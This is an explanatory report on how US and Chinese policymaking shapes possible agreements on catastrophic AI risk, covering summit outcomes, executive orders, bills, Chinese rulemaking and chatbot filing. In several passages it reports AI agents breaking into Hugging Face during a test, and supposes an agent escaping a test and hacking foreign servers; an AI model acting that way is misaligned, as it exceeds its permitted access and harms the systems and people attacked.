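# How US and Chinese policymaking affects the prospects for agreements on catastrophic AI risk

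## What would the United States and China need to agree on, and how far have they got?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model is a single program that can write software, answer scientific questions, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers make one by running a learning procedure over huge amounts of data, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. This training run is expensive, but copying the finished model costs almost nothing. Companies in the United States and China lead the field, so any international limit on the most dangerous forms of frontier AI would depend on both governments.

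Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a vast scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. People who worry about these outcomes mostly fear that someone will misuse a model, as when a terrorist group gets expert help with a pathogen, or that an AI system will pursue something its operators did not intend and may be unable to stop. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that talks with China could cover both uncontrollable autonomous AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

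### Why one country's restraint may fail

If the United States stopped training more capable models and China carried on, the danger from American laboratories would stop growing, and Chinese developers who learn from American models might slow down a little. But a pathogen or a runaway agent that began in China would still reach Americans, who would have weaker tools to deal with it. The same holds with the countries reversed. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent made a version of this argument in November when he said that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

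A government that prefers joint restraint will still press on if it trusts its rival too little, so an agreement would have to raise that trust. In an example with invented numbers, a government scores the outcomes as 10 if both countries hold back, 8 if it alone presses on, 4 if both press on, and 0 if it alone holds back. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* and pressing on is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds.

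Now suppose the government could catch a violation early enough to restart its own programme, so that holding back alone scores 2 instead of 0. The confidence it needs then falls to one-half. Good information about the rival therefore reduces the harm from misplaced trust, as well as giving grounds for trust where the rival deserves it. But if pressing on alone scores 12, more than joint restraint, no value of *p* is high enough to make holding back the better choice. The government would rather break the agreement, and better information won't change that unless breaking it also brings a penalty.

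### From a hotline to a halt

Possible agreements run from modest to very ambitious, and the more ambitious ones need much more checking.

| Agreement | What each government would do | What its rival would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack | Very little in advance |
| Exchange of testing methods | Share how its experts test models for dangerous abilities | Little, since each side can try the methods itself |
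| Notice of large training runs | Announce runs above an agreed size before they start | Whether the list is complete |
| Limits on training | Keep runs under a ceiling, or attach safety conditions to them | The size and conduct of every large run |
| Halt | Stop training more capable models | That no such run is under way, even in secret |

A hotline and an exchange of testing methods are confidence-building measures, which are limited steps meant to reduce misunderstanding without capping AI capabilities. Giving notice of training runs is another such measure, but it reveals more, because a government that announces a run tells its rival roughly how much computing power it has and when to expect a stronger model.

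Agreements at this level and above need a way to define which training runs they cover. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of operations (FLOP). Computation is convenient to regulate because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, all of which leave traces. But it is only a rough proxy for danger. As methods improve, developers can achieve the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

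A halt offers the largest reward for cheating, because one secret training run would put the cheater ahead of a rival that has stopped. In one respect, a full halt would be easier to check than a ceiling, because an inspector who finds a busy cluster of AI chips would only have to establish that it is training a frontier model, not how large the training run is. Even that is hard, because the same chips also run finished models for customers.

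Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a state is doing, through one's own intelligence or with the other side's cooperation. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping an agreement. For example, a government might monitor a data centre by photographing it from a satellite, then verify compliance by deciding whether the activity inside breaks a limit on training. Two governments with the same picture may decide differently.

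Any of the five agreements can be tested with the same three questions.

- **What can each state credibly promise?** A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be costly or hard. A leader's spoken assurance and a ratified treaty differ a good deal on this score.
- **What can it carry out at home?** Private companies do most of the training. A government that promises a ceiling has to know what those companies are running and be able to stop them.
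- **What can it prove to a rival?** A state may keep its word scrupulously and still fail to convince anyone, particularly if the proof would expose military or commercial secrets.

A hotline can do some good even if the answers to these questions are weak, but a limit on AI training would fail if any one answer were bad.

### The official contacts, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They exchanged views on risks but issued no joint statement.

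The first substantive understanding came that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had previously resisted declaring this publicly, while a US national security memorandum issued the month before had already ruled out using AI to bypass launch procedures. The Lima statement therefore restated existing US policy. It also included no means of verification, and outsiders cannot see the software and command procedures that determine whether a human really decides.

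Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and China's president agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. China used the same phrase, but the two governments explained it differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the White House named rare earths as a supply-chain concern, while China's main readout did not. It also finds that the summit's new Board of Trade, a forum for managing trade in "non-sensitive goods", appeared to leave out AI and advanced chips.

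On AI, the summit seems to have produced little more than an opening for talks. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited it with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". By July the two governments were preparing such talks, and Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington. Trade negotiators discussed AI first, on 20 September in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which has only one sentence on the subject.

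Xi's state visit to Washington on 23 to 25 September 2026 produced the most specific text so far. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Item seven establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November 2026, and adds a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l waterways* (2026), uses almost the same sentences, but it says the next exchange will take place "by" November rather than in November, and it calls the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue.

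The two governments also had a small dispute over the name. Researchers generally keep "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version, replying that it "respects the US side's wording". Beijing's own list says "AI" throughout. The two governments can hold talks while using different names, but a binding limit would need a single definition of what it limits.

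The governments also differed over how much they had agreed to do. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the two presidents would "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". That goes further than exchanging views. Trump, who was refusing to slow American development, had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi spoke of keeping AI always under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, though analysts in the article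 thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

In the following weeks Beijing presented the bilateral talks as a step towards global governance of AI. A foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. On 23 October Wang called on the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent described the Dialogue in narrower, more practical terms in a New York speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

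**Shenzhen, November 2026.** Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, around that year's APEC summit, and the two accounts differ most on this meeting. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he also said that no major military operation should start without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first promise but might well comply with the second.

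Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. In its one sentence on AI, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, and the only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Bessent may have taken a general remark about human control for a specific military commitment, or Xi may have made the commitment and Beijing preferred not to publish it. Either way, the understanding is weaker than the one in Lima, where China stated its position publicly.

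Washington had not yet published its own account to compare with Xinhua's when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, carried by The Straits Times. On 20 November, Trump said in the White House briefing room, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". That was a change from September. But he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them, according to a National Public Radio report carried by KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

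### The Dialogue, the incident channel and Miami

It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue has met as a separate body. The September texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, and the most likely candidate is the New York trade talks of 20 September. The Korea Times took the promised November exchange to be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said beforehand would "advance" the Dialogue. If a conversation between the presidents counts, both governments have kept to their timetable. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the remarks Trump and Bessent made on 20 November mention a session of officials and technical experts. This is weak evidence that none took place, since a summit readout might not mention a meeting of specialists.

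The incident channel is similarly unfinished. Both governments agreed in September to establish it, and in November Bessent described it as a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent named runaway agents and weapons capabilities only as subjects he thought future talks could address, not as an agreed scope.

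If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and began breaking into Chinese servers, the company might know for days before the US government did. Officials might then hesitate to report an accident that China could mistake for an attack, or that would reveal a secret capability. A useful channel for such cases needs rules, agreed in advance, on what triggers a warning, how certain the sender has to be, and whether the receiver may ask questions.

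Of the five possible agreements, the two governments have accepted the hotline in principle, and one government has said it expects an exchange of testing methods. The outcomes they announced in Washington and Shenzhen do not include notice of training runs, limits on training or a halt. Trump's "joint guardrails" could in theory come to mean any of these. The promises about human control of weapons cover only how armed forces use AI, not how it is developed.

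The presidents are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Reports of the announcement mention no plans for AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington was removing much of the substance from the formal G20 agenda, so anything new on AI will probably come from the two leaders' private talks. They will have more urgent business than AI guardrails, because Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, China has threatened countermeasures, and their trade truce expires on 10 January.

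## How does each country make rules on advanced AI?

If Trump and Xi agree on guardrails, in Miami or later, AI laboratories won't have to change anything until authorities in their own country turn the agreement into a rule. The president, a federal agency, Congress or a state could do this in the United States, and a ministry, the State Council (the cabinet) or the national legislature could do it in China. China is a party-state, which means that Communist Party bodies direct the government ministries beneath them. Many outsiders oversimplify both systems by concluding that Beijing simply decides while Washington argues.

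### What an American president can do alone

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote and takes effect once signed, but it can put new duties on private companies only where an existing statute allows it. The next president can cancel it just as quickly. Biden's order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters' note *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*.

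Trump's own order on frontier models began with an announcement in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic said it considered its model Mythos too great a cybersecurity risk to release to the public. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says members of the administration then began to think that some regulation might be prudent. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The draft awaiting Trump's signature in May allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump postponed the signing because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead. PBS's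 *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he signed a voluntary version less than two weeks later, on 2 June. The signed version reduced the limit from 90 days to 30.

The US order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests. A developer may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model's ability to help someone design a pathogen would not trigger a review. Because the benchmark is secret, Beijing cannot know where the threshold is.

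The June order is still in force, but the president's policy has since changed. In mid-September Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 29 September he signed a one-page accord with six technology companies, which volunteered to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a lighter approach than the June order. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

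Yet by early December the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that deadline and describes the administration's current practice as approval before release in all but name. If that is right, the administration has gone well beyond the June text. Companies presumably cooperate to stay on good terms with the president, and a successor could drop the arrangement without repealing anything.

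### Agencies and Congress

Federal agencies write binding rules under powers granted by Congress. Normally an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, responds to the important ones, and defends the result in court if someone sues. This often takes more than a year. Export controls go faster because Congress has exempted them from most of the procedure. On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions through an interim rule intended to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Agencies can also withdraw such rules quickly. Commerce introduced the AI Diffusion rule, which set worldwide controls on advanced chips and AI models, in January 2025 and rescinded it that May.

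A general federal duty to make frontier AI safe would need an act of Congress. US legislation has many veto players, meaning people or bodies that must consent to a change in policy. The House, the Senate and the president must all agree, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Committees can also stop a bill by never taking it up.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of an AI bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) said it would be the first comprehensive federal regime for AI. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up. The House Science Committee approved eleven of the pieces in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this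 Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The part about catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee and is now one of three serious proposals.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Main government power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the House since 23 July; Trahan has revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
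| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December | Independent organisations | Approve or refuse every advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit the growth of capabilities |

None of these bills is law. Any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to introduce them again.

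The SAFE AI Act matters most for an agreement with China. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. A president who promised Beijing to cap training would need a very similar power. The bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, has defended it more modestly, as clear rules plus "an outside set of eyes", in a statement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

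Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Lau and colleagues, they will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would still need four Republican votes in the Senate to end debate on a bill. Overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. A law is possible, since several Republicans support some form of mandatory testing, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its scope and timing as uncertain. Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

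Shocks can put AI on the congressional agenda quickly, but a bill written quickly can fail to cover the problem that prompted it. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing, and systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so the bill probably would not have covered it. A rival bill, which MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes, would instead require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before deployment,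 though a company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Companies also draft legislation. Anthropic circulated its own bill to lawmakers in the autumn. After it leaked, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### The states, and who can overrule them

For now, the binding American rules on frontier AI safety come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's law-firm summary, *United States*.

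Federal preemption means a valid federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of requirements than fifty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, their trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

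Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a statement under which a federal scheme would override some state laws that conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the argument by Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC that neither a president nor an agency has the authority to do this. The pressure may still have had an effect. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

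The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision makes the federal rules a floor, preempting only weaker state laws. The other two proposals also leave stronger state laws in place. Industry still wants a single standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticized the earlier draft's three-year preemption, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

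State laws make American AI policy harder for the federal government to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's executive order with one signature, but after a year of effort he has not removed California's law. State laws would do less to support an agreement with China, because a state legislature answers to its own voters and can amend its law regardless of what a president has told Beijing.

### How a Chinese rule took shape

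China's first detailed AI rules grew out of a dispute about a news app. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) starts from the finished rules and traces who was behind each provision. It describes Chinese AI policymaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events in the economy and society create a need for policy. Communist Party ideology and Xi's own views shape how officials understand that need. Academics, journalists, think tanks and companies then debate what to do, and finally party and government bodies draft the rule. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets a direction and can make the final decision if he wants to, but Sheehan found no sign that he took an active part in writing specific AI rules.

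Chinese state media began attacking news apps such as Toutiao in 2017, because their algorithms chose stories for each reader and so weakened the Communist Party's control over what people saw. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms. By then, a magazine article drawing on the work of Chinese labour sociologists had caused a public outcry by showing how delivery apps' algorithms exploited drivers and put them in danger. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft rule in August 2021 that addressed the party's concern about news and also protected workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Officials who were then cracking down on large technology companies got clauses on unfair pricing added to the rule. Four agencies signed the final version that December.

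Companies influenced the next rules. Tencent persuaded regulators to replace the alarming word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis", according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). The CAC finished its deep synthesis rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It then decided the rule was inadequate for chatbots and published a new draft by April 2023. That draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which a chatbot may never be able to guarantee. The final version was significantly less restrictive.

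This is good evidence against the idea that top leaders dictate China's rules. But Sheehan's method is more likely to pick up influences that leave a public record, such as magazine articles, than conversations among party leaders, which usually don't. These rules also mostly concern online services, and leaders might control policy much more tightly on a matter of national survival.

### Does Beijing simply decide?

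Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the classic argument against this belief in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of decisions about large energy projects. They called the system "fragmented authoritarianism". Below the top leaders, authority is split among ministries and provinces, many of which have equal rank and so cannot give each other orders. They have to bargain, and they send disputes they cannot settle to a higher authority.

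Chinese agencies appear to compete for control of AI policy, somewhat as congressional committees do in Washington. Nine party and government bodies signed general guidance on algorithms in September 2021, though they may have been dividing the work amicably. Changes in which agency takes the lead are stronger evidence of competition. Sheehan suggested in 2023 that the Cyberspace Administration of China's dominance might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content. This autumn, the commerce and science ministries proposed new controls on AI exports, while the economic planning agency announced a push for legislation.

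The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described a second habit, policy experimentation. China's central government lets some localities try a policy, then decides from the results whether to spread it or drop it. The special economic zones of the 1980s are the best-known example, and Shenzhen and Shanghai passed their own AI laws in 2022. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) likewise describes a mix of central direction, provincial control and competitive local markets. National regulators experiment by subject, writing a separate rule for each use of AI. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* calls this approach "small steps".

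Experimenting with rules works well for deepfakes, since officials can correct a poor rule after seeing the results, but it works badly for catastrophic risk. If a city relaxed its controls on autonomous agents as a pilot and an agent escaped, the damage would spread beyond the city.

The October export controls are the best current test of whether Beijing makes rules without outside input. On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them in AI, to a catalogue of restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The ministries gave the public a month to comment, which fits Sheehan's account. But they also required companies to register any export of these technologies, including deals already under way, from that same day until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk (2026) found no precedent for this in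 earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

Here the ministries decided first and consulted afterwards, and the US government did the same a month later with its interim rule on chips. Both governments can move very fast on trade controls they regard as a matter of national security, so China's political system cannot fully explain the speed of the October announcement.

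China's party leaders can impose whatever policy they choose, but policy isn't normally made that way. No Chinese court or legislature could stop a measure that Xi insisted on. But he can attend personally to only a few things, and everything else goes through ministries that consult, compete and sometimes change their minds. Xi would probably pay attention to a limit on frontier AI, but probably not to the definitions and exemptions needed to make it work.

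### A threshold both countries have used

The October draft would cover the core technology of any large model that passes one of three tests:

- training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- the model has a "global leading" capability, meaning a place in the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or some other measure.

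In the United States, Biden's 2023 order and the AI Diffusion rule used the first number as a threshold, and California's law and the FRONTIER Act use it too. China's commerce ministry said that it had consulted international practice. Officials in both countries have therefore found the same compute threshold workable, so negotiators would not need to argue about units.

If the two countries adopted 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a ceiling today, they would still argue about fairness, because American companies would bear almost the entire burden. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fifth of that threshold, and that no released Chinese model had crossed it by 20 October.

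The parameter test comes closer to the level of China's most advanced models, and four Chinese models already meet its threshold of two trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for any one task. These models look weaker than they are when measured in FLOP. But a developer could deliberately keep a model below the parameter threshold, and the top-ten test depends on rankings that often disagree.

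The draft is also meant mainly to protect intellectual property and state security, which is a different purpose from that of a safety agreement. It controls what leaves China but would not stop a company from training a dangerous model there. Because it exempts technology that is already public, it gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, the opposite of what a government worried about misuse would want.

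### From a framework to a law

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is China's fullest official treatment of catastrophic AI risk, but it has no legal force. A national standards committee known as TC260 published it in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The framework discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and suggests ways to grade and reduce risks.

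However, TC260's documents can become more binding over time. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites an earlier TC260 document on generative AI services that calls for safety evaluations before deployment. Regulators later used that document when deciding whether to accept a company's model filing. They could start using parts of Framework 2.0 the same way without a new law.

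China may also pass a law on AI. On 3 November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards could cover training, whereas most existing rules apply to services the public uses.

There are reasons to wait for a draft before giving this much weight. The commission cannot pass laws; the standing committee of the National People's Congress does that, normally after three readings. The Chinese government has also raised expectations before. A 2017 government plan set out steps towards a full system of AI regulation by 2030, and in 2023 Sheehan expected a national AI law. Later official plans contained only a general call for "legislative efforts for the healthy development of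 AI". *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) reports that many observers took this as a pause.

### What the rules are for, and how fast they can change

RAND's *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap* identifies three areas where the US and China diverge on general-purpose AI: the focus of domestic regulation, its main principles, and how each country wants to carry out international governance.

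China began by regulating what people see online, and its rule on recommendation algorithms requires companies to "actively transmit positive energy". American measures mostly begin with what a model can do or how large its developer is, and Trump's June order treats "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation. Internationally, Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre, while Bessent has talked about two governments comparing their testing methods.

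*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* is more hopeful. It compares more than 40 American and Chinese documents and finds moderate overlap in how the two countries develop AI governance, including an interest in technical solutions. But some of the American evidence comes from Biden's order, which Trump had already revoked. The study also questions whether general statements about wanting to work with international partners amount to real agreement. Still, the two countries' rules have become more similar in 2026. China's commerce ministry has proposed thresholds based on computation and capability, and Congress is considering reviews before release, which Chinese regulators already require for public chatbots.

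The timetables differ more than the content does.

| Rule | Time from first public text to effect | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June 2026 | None | Any president |
| FRONTIER Act | Six months so far, and not yet law | If it passes, a later Congress with the president's signature, or over a veto |
| California's frontier AI law | About a year | The state legislature, Congress through preemption, or a court |
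| China's rule on recommendation algorithms | Six months | The agencies that issued it, or party leaders |
| China's interim export registration | None | The commerce ministry, or party leaders |

In the United States, a president can make some rules quickly, but the next president can remove them quickly too. Statutes are slow to pass and hard to repeal. China's top leaders don't face this trade-off between speed and durability, because the same few people can speed up a measure, soften it or withdraw it. At lower levels, the agencies that bargained over a rule may be reluctant to reopen it, which makes some rules stable for reasons other than law.

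This difference would affect how soon each country could carry out an agreement. China could issue a rule within hours, as it did for exports in October, requiring its companies to register large training runs. An American president could ask companies to volunteer the same information, but would probably need a new law to compel them. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later. Negotiators would have to decide whether China should wait for the United States, or whether the United States could offer something in the meantime that China would accept as equivalent.

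## How does each country enforce its rules on companies and local governments?

China's commerce ministry can quickly order companies to register their AI exports, but it will learn of many exports only if the companies comply. American officials also rely on frontier AI labs to report what they are doing internally. The countries differ more in what officials can do once they suspect a company of hiding something.

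### How a Chinese chatbot gets permission

A company needs permission from the CAC, China's internet regulator, before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that means nearly any public chatbot. The requirement comes from the rules that took effect in August 2023, and the process now runs roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its own model and training data, then writes up the results in a security self-assessment.
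2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province, enclosing the assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and put their own questions to the model. They can send the company away to fix problems.
4. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision.
5. The CAC publishes the name of each approved service with a filing number, which the company has to display.

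The company also files its algorithm in a separate registry, introduced with the rule on recommendation algorithms. According to Sheehan, that filing covers how the company trained the algorithm and on which datasets, and the public sees only a limited version.

An app that only calls a model already on the CAC's list needs a simpler registration, with the provincial office alone. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 of these registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The registrations that provincial offices handle alone are therefore growing faster than the filings.

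The tests mostly cover content. TC260, the national standards committee, set out the main checks in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and a national standard took over most of them in November 2025.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
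| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

TC260 lists 31 risks for these tests to cover. The first are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields like medicine. A company also cannot pass with a model that refuses to discuss China's history or political system at all.

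The same document tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no test for these abilities. A chatbot could therefore meet every pass mark in the table without anyone checking whether it can help design a pathogen.

The filing process also begins too late to prevent a laboratory accident. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so training needs no permission. An unreleased Chinese model that broke out of a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July, would probably never have gone through a filing. China also lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

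The export controls that two ministries proposed in October address catastrophic risk more directly. Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, notes that they would ban exports of AI with a high success rate at writing malicious code, escaping isolated test environments or replicating itself. A Chinese company could still build such a system and use it in China. Developers would need an "automatic licence" to publish other frontier models openly, and Colville thinks this requirement would give the ministries a way to delay or block a release later.

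### Long tolerance, then sudden pressure

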